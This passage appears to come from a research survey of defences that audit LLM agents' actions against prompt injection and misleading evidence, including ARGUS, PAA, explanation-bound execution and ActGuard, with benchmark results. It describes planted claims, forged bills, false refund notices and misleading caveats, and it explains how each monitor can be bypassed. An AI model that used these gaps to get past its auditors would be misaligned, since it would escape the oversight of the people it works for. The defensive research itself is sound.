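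The score favours caution, because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours and rejecting everything would earn $158/238 = 66.4\%$. A model that accepted 90% of both groups would score 36.9%, so it could gain 29.5 points by switching to rejecting every claim. Large gains therefore do not show that the models became better at telling true claims from rumours. The final scores are more informative, because with fictional names they ranged from 68.3% to 76.8%, which no model could reach without accepting some true claims. Every model scored lower with real names. The warning also included an instruction to answer "uncertain" if the claim had only abductive support, so the experiment cannot separate the value of the monitor's analysis from the effect of that instruction and the new option.

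The monitor is best suited to claims about a single fact, such as a death toll or a suspect's identity. These made up 75.9% of the rumours and 90.0% of the true claims. Support for other conclusions may be spread over several posts. For example, a reader has to compare two altitude readings from different times to establish that a plane descended rapidly. Neither reading is enough alone, so the monitor labels both abductive and withdraws them. Among the eight true claims that interpreted the evidence in this way, it found direct support for two. Eight cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the failure follows from the labelling rule.

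Direct support was also missing for about 60% of the true single-fact claims. The classifier may have mislabeled some of these. Other labels may be correct, because the feeds were designed to suggest their target without presenting it as established. A model that answers "uncertain" to a true claim that the posts don't establish has reasoned well, but the score counts this as an error.

Hu and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a version that would list the premises a conclusion needs, link each to its source post and check the steps between them. In the plane example, it would have to verify that the readings came from the same aircraft. It would still need a separate fact check, because the monitor treats posts as accurate, and one false post stating the claim outright would keep it from raising an alarm.

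### Testing for stubbornness as well as credulity

A monitor that rejects every challenge can't be misled by one, but it also keeps every mistake. A fair test therefore has to include misleading challenges, which the monitor should block, and sound new information, which it should accept. Let $b$ be the share of misleading challenges it blocks and $a$ the share of sound ones it accepts. A monitor that accepts a fixed share of challenges without looking at their content has

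$$a + b = 1,$$

however strict or lenient it is. Only a total above 1 shows that it can tell the two kinds apart. If the Grounded Monitor accepted a claim exactly when it found a grounding post, its total would be $0.388 + 0.937 = 1.325$. That is better than chance, though these were claims for a reader to accept rather than challenges to a conclusion already reached.

The most thorough study of both sides tests models under peer pressure. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 open-weight models questions alone, then again after telling them that several other models agreed on a different answer. Resistance is the share of correct answers a model keeps when the peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrects when the peers are right. Without any defence, models abandoned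 a correct answer for that of a unanimous wrong group on 22.8% of general-knowledge questions and 71.0% of questions that required recalling a specific fact.

Five ways of prompting models to resist pressure while still answering immediately all traded off resistance against receptivity. The strongest published method, Reflection, raised resistance on the general-knowledge test by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3, so the total fell. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of the five prompts to avoid this trade-off, telling the model to favour neither side and to change its answer only for a reason it could name, but the same trade-off appeared. They argue that the model has only its own answer and the peers' answer to go on, so an instruction can change which one it favours but cannot help it tell when the peers are right.

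Asking models to work through the question before answering raised both resistance (by 7.2 points) and receptivity (by 9.6), but only in general-knowledge subjects where they could reliably derive the answer. On hard science questions and factual recall, it raised one and lowered the other, as the other methods did.

These experiments tested prompts, and the peers usually gave little or no argument, so a monitor that can examine reasons might do better. The result still suggests that making a monitor stricter will mostly make it reject more sound updates. To accept more sound updates while rejecting more unsound ones, it probably needs something new to check the challenge against, such as its own calculation or the supplier's contract record.

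Measuring only how often a model accepts valid corrections can make a gullible model look good. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that the small model Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.74% of valid corrections on a test of knowledge and reasoning, while the much stronger GPT-4o accepted 85.32%. The paper attributes the small model's higher rate to its greater deference to outside information, which would also make it easier to mislead.

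Besides testing defences on both kinds of update, Hu and colleagues suggest in their one-relation paper that researchers measure how much legitimate work the agent completes and how much overhead the checks add.

Neither Grounded Continuation nor the Grounded Monitor has been tested on both misleading and valid challenges to an agent's existing conclusions. Such a test could challenge each of a set of correct conclusions with a misleading caveat in one run and a real exception in another, matched in length and apparent source. For a monitor that keeps a map, the test should also include runs in which a trusted record later refutes the misleading caveat, and count how often the original conclusion and everything built on it are restored.

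## Checks on whether an action is justified before it runs

A wrong conclusion in a reasoning trace usually does little damage until the agent acts on it. Developers can therefore check each state-changing tool call (one that pays, sends, deletes or saves something) just before it runs, and allow it only if the agent has a complete justification for it.

ARGUS, the defence by Weng and colleagues, checks whether an action is justified when the user's request leaves important details open. For example, a request to pay the latest electricity bill contains neither the amount nor the account. A defence that only compares each action with the request can't distinguish a correct payment from a fraudulent one, since both use the payment tool that the request requires. Forbidding the agent to act on anything in outside text would block legitimate tasks, such as doing what Alice asked in her email.

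### How ARGUS builds a justification

ARGUS records each run as a graph of the texts the agent has read and the actions it has proposed. An arrow leads from every text in the model's input to the action that followed, and from each action to the text it returned. Because a text gets an arrow to an action just by being in the input, the arrows show possible influence, not support or defeat as in an argument graph.

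The graph starts with the system prompt and the user's request, which ARGUS treats as benign. From the request, a model extracts three limits on the task, covering matters such as its type, its scope and what the user has authorised. The limits leave open whatever the user left open. The audit then has four steps, each of which relies on a language model:

1. **Label the text.** When a text arrives, ARGUS divides it into spans and labels each one benign or anomalous. A span is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing earlier supports. For example, an appeal to a compliance policy is anomalous unless the agent has looked up that policy. ARGUS keeps anomalous spans, because deleting them made agents worse at their tasks, but they cannot justify an action.
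2. **Trace the details.** When the agent proposes a state-changing action, ARGUS follows the graph backwards to find the spans that support each detail, such as the amount and the account. A detail may follow from a calculation instead of appearing word for word. If ARGUS finds no source for a detail, it treats the support as anomalous.
3. **Test the benign evidence alone.** If any detail has anomalous support, ARGUS checks whether the benign spans would establish it by themselves. This avoids blocking a correct payment just because a planted note repeats the right amount.
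4. **Check the limits.** The action as a whole must stay within the user's task.

If $B$ is the set of benign spans and $L$ the set of limits, ARGUS releases an action $a$ exactly when

$$(\text{no detail of } a \text{ has anomalous support} \ \text{ or } \ B \models a) \quad\text{and}\quad a \text{ respects } L.$$

Here, $\models$ denotes a model's judgement that the evidence is sufficient, not a proof. When ARGUS blocks an action, it returns feedback on what to verify, and the agent can try again.

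In one published case, a bill contained a planted claim that a service charge was due to a second account. The extra transfer still looked like part of paying a bill, so the limits alone would not have stopped it. ARGUS blocked it because nothing supported the claim. In another case, a landlord's notice determined what the agent should update, and ARGUS allowed the update.

### Results on AgentLure

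The AgentLure benchmark has ten tasks in each of four settings: banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. It pairs each task once with each of the eight injection types classified earlier, making 320 attacked cases. The planted text arrives in tool descriptions, tool outputs, retrieved documents, memory, installed skills or messages from other agents. Two of the researchers checked every case, with good agreement ($\kappa = 0.78$), and sent 23 back for rewriting. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was both the agent and the auditor.

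| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Unattacked tasks with a blocked action | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | – | 1.00× |
| ToolFilter (allows only tools the request seems to need) | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 25.0% | 0.81× |
| DRIFT (checks actions against a plan made from the request) | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 7.5% | 2.88× |
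| MELON (reruns the agent with the request masked and compares) | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 35.0% | 1.27× |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 7.5% | 1.24× |

ARGUS reduced successful attacks from 92 to 12. How much it interferes with ordinary work is less certain because only 40 tasks had no attack. The agent completed 37 of them without a defence and 35 with ARGUS, which blocked at least one action in three tasks.

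Without a defence, attacks prevented many more tasks than they hijacked. Task completion fell by 54 percentage points, although only 28.8% of attacks achieved their aim. ARGUS stopped most of the attackers' actions, but the agent under attack still completed the user's task only about a third of the time.

Most of the protection depends on the labels. Treating every text as benign let 25.0% of attacks succeed, almost as many as without a defence. Removing the test of benign evidence raised the rate to 11.2%, removing the extracted limits to 8.1%, and removing the tracing step to 7.5%. The 25.0% figure partly reflects the design, because the tracing step has little to flag if no span is anomalous. Without labels, invented conditions succeeded 47.5% of the time and malicious skills 42.5%, so the defence against these types depends most on correct labelling.

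Attackers who knew the defence in full succeeded in 19 of 320 attacks (5.9%), with one final attempt per attack. The increase came mainly from misleading messages between agents, which succeeded six times in 40, up from one. Messages between agents normally report what someone else decided or authorised, so a false report looks ordinary. No other type of attack succeeded more than 7.5% of the time.

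### Which defeats leave a gap in the justification

AgentLure did not test attacks by how they defeat an inference, but ARGUS's rules suggest what would happen in the electricity-bill example:

| Planted text | What the agent does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A service charge is due to another account | Proposes a second payment | Blocked, because nothing supports the charge |
| The supplier now takes payments at account Z | Proposes to pay account Z | Blocked if ARGUS labels the claim anomalous, because the bill supports only account A |
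| A tampered tool returns a bill for 184 euros | Proposes to pay 184 euros | Released, because the only bill supports that amount |
| The supplier has given up its email address | Withholds the payment | Not checked, because the agent proposes no action |
| The supplier has changed banks, which removes the agent's objection to a forged bill | Pays the forger | Released, because the amount and account both come from the bill |

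Planted premises and added steps are easiest to catch when they bring in a new payee, charge or condition that genuine evidence does not support. When the attacker replaces the evidence itself, the action appears to be supported. Weng and colleagues report such a failure with a forged invoice, where the only account available was the attacker's. They suggest using signed records and comparing them with other records, which would test the premise rather than the action.

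The fourth row shows a more general limit, which is that a check on proposed actions has nothing to examine when planted text persuades the agent not to act. An attacker who wants a bill to go unpaid or a warning to go unsent could therefore bypass the audit.

ARGUS would probably allow an action that results from a true but misleading qualification, as in the one-relation attack. Suppose a code-review agent reads a true but irrelevant note about memory bounds and then approves a vulnerable program. The note agrees with the code, so ARGUS would have little reason to label it anomalous, and the program's name comes from the user's request. With no anomalous support to investigate, ARGUS would skip the test of benign evidence. If it did run the test, the note would count as benign evidence.

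One possible remedy is to always run this test on the original source without the added note. An approval that depends on the note would be suspect. This would work only if the model can judge the original code correctly.

### The source of a value and the reason for acting

A payment can be unjustified even when the account number and amount are genuine. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, describe an attack on an agent that handles refunds. In an ordinary run, the agent correctly flagged one order as already refunded. In the attacked run, it read a false notice that this refund had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against genuine records, found that they matched, and refunded the customer again.

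Their auditor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), therefore traces where the value of each part of an action came from and what led the agent to choose it. A tool's output may be a proper source for an amount but lack the authority to introduce a new rule. PAA blocks an action if a source that an attacker could reach has a material, unwarranted effect on it and either steers the decision without authority or conflicts with other evidence. A program confirms that each passage the auditor cites occurs in the record, but a model interprets the passage.

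The researchers tested PAA and an adapted version of ARGUS on recorded runs of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The runs included 479 successful attacks, each paired with an ordinary run of the same task. These are the results for tool calls:

| Auditing model | Agent | ARGUS: harmful calls blocked | ARGUS: other calls blocked | PAA: harmful calls blocked | PAA: other calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
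| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 75.4% | 48.1% | 86.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Codex | 77.8% | 20.0% | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | 89.9% | 64.0% | 91.4% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 90.4% | 38.7% | 77.3% | 14.5% |

When the count also included final messages to users, which the adapted ARGUS could not judge, ARGUS with Claude Sonnet 5 blocked only 44% to 47% of harmful actions. These rates are not comparable with the 3.8% on AgentLure, because every attack in this collection had already succeeded against an undefended agent. The researchers were also comparing their own method with a competitor's method that they had adapted. Still, the results suggest that ARGUS's low refusal rate on 40 short tasks does not hold for longer work.

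PAA does not solve the problem of misleading qualifications. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor misses text that passes as data but steers a decision, when no visible evidence contradicts it. A true caveat contradicts no visible evidence, so PAA could block it only by recognising that it was steering the decision.

### Checking an agent's claims against the server's records

A server can require the agent to make specific claims about an action and check those, instead of reconstructing the agent's reasons. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, July 2026) describes such a design. With each tool call, the agent must submit a form with the purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the risk level and any untrusted text it relied on. The server compares these entries with its own records of the user's request, the organisation's policy and the actual call.

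For a numerical limit such as an amount, the values must satisfy

$$\text{amount in the call} \le \text{amount claimed} \le \text{amount the request permits}.$$

If the user permits payments of up to 100 euros, the server will reject a payment of 184 euros however good the agent's explanation is. But if the limit is 200 euros, the server will accept the tampered bill unless it has another record of what the user owes.

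The check can allow an action, send it to a person for review, or deny it. The server combines this result with those of the existing access controls and applies the strictest. An explanation can therefore lead to a stricter decision but can never give an agent extra permissions. The check tests claims about the action, not about what caused the model to choose it, so it doesn't depend on faithful reasoning traces. For the same reason, it would not detect that an irrelevant caveat had changed a code reviewer's verdict.

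Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and the check gave the specified result in all of them, allowing none of 96 serious contradictions. Those specified results were derived from the same rules the software implements, so the test shows that the program follows its rules but doesn't show that the rules stop attacks. In another test of 12 attack proposals based on the AgentDojo benchmark, the ordinary controls had already sent all 12 to human review, and the new check changed those results to denials. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the check.

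Models also have to fill in the form correctly. In a trial with four models, two produced a valid form on all 24 first attempts, while a third did so on only two attempts.

### Required facts and lasting records

A developer can also specify which facts must be established before an agent may act. The essay *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, September 2026) describes a monitor that records each fact, its source and when the agent observed it. In the essay's example, an agent proposes a refund, but the record shows that the customer has not yet sent the item back. The monitor blocks the refund, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return. Facts can also expire, so an agent that checked a calendar early in a conversation may have to check it again before booking a meeting.

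This kind of requirement resembles the unnamed rule that protected an objection in the electricity-bill example. If the payment tool accepts a new account only after the user confirms it, a planted explanation cannot override the requirement. As in that example, a genuine change of account has to wait, and the developer must also have foreseen the danger.

Barke and Murali also propose that an agent should not act on a belief that later evidence has contradicted. This rule would handle many rebuttals but could miss an undercutter, which need not contradict the belief. They did not test their proposals in experiments. They also warn that two monitors can reach different verdicts on the same run if they divide it into events differently.

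The record format in *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), which shares only its name with Kim and Yang's score, leaves more room for undercutters. It has separate fields for premises, warrants, defeaters and the relations between arguments, along with a verdict and any missing evidence. An agent may not make a lasting change without such a record. The verdict assesses only whether a claim has enough support. The system that receives it decides whether to act, and must hold the action if the record is incomplete.

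The main illustration is an imagined flood rescue. A prediction model gives a boat trip through a northern channel a 0.92 chance of success, but according to the record, the situation is also unlike those the model can predict reliably. In argumentation terms, this undercuts the prediction without giving any reason to think the channel is blocked. The controller holds the boat and sends a drone, which finds debris. That observation is a rebuttal, and the controller chooses a southern route.

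The numbers in the example are invented, and Chang and Chang did not test whether the format improves decisions. They specify results that would count against it, such as finding that an agent required to write these records does no better than an identical agent without them. They also concede that "Gates verify field consistency, not field truth", so an agent that records false evidence could pass every check.

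A separate field for warrants is still useful. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a record omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied. To enforce a rule that agents must answer every challenge to a warrant, a developer therefore needs to record both the warrant and the challenge.

### Delays, refusals and the auditor's judgement

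Checks that an ordinary program can perform add very little delay. Zhu and Wang's comparison took at most 0.33 milliseconds in 95% of local tests, and Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a check that also writes a tamper-evident record. Most of the computation comes from using language models to interpret text, as ARGUS does. ARGUS uses 24% more tokens, which is a moderate increase, but the researchers measured it on short tasks.

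Wrongful refusals are probably the bigger problem. If an auditor has a 7% chance of blocking each legitimate action and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 30% of tasks with five such actions. In the recorded runs, PAA with Claude Sonnet 5 interrupted 5% to 7% of the ordinary runs that changed anything before the final answer. It also withheld a finished result in 8% to 14% of ordinary runs.

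Most blocks would also be mistakes if attacks were rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 advances an attack, and an auditor blocks 86% of those actions and 6% of all others. The share of its blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.86}{0.001 \times 0.86 + 0.999 \times 0.06} \approx 1.4\%.$$

A person reviewing these blocked actions would see about 70 legitimate ones for each harmful one and might start approving them without checking. Zhu and Wang similarly warn that a verified explanation may make reviewers too confident.

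An auditor can reduce this burden by repairing an action instead of refusing it. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces a suspicious tool choice or detail to the text that led to it, and a second model judges whether that text contains a planted instruction. If it does, ActGuard hides only that passage and has the agent propose a new action. On tasks that included legitimate instructions from third parties, *ActGuard* reports few successful attacks and nearly normal task completion. But a misleading caveat contains no instruction, so ActGuard would probably leave it in place.

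All the checks that interpret free text depend on a model's judgement, so changing the model can change the results considerably. When Liu and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.5, PAA's rate of wrongful blocks across all Claude Code actions rose from 6.0% to 21.9%. On Codex, the share of harmful actions it blocked fell from 86.0% to 67.9%. An auditor may also be manipulated, since it reads the same planted text as the agent. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found that models choosing an action responded to labels showing where evidence came from, but that unauthorised evidence still influenced them somewhat.

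PAA did worst on code review, where it blocked 33% to 78% of harmful actions, depending on the agent and the auditing model. In 58% of the misses, the auditor misjudged whether the planted text made a material difference to the action. Detecting a misleading qualification requires the same judgement.
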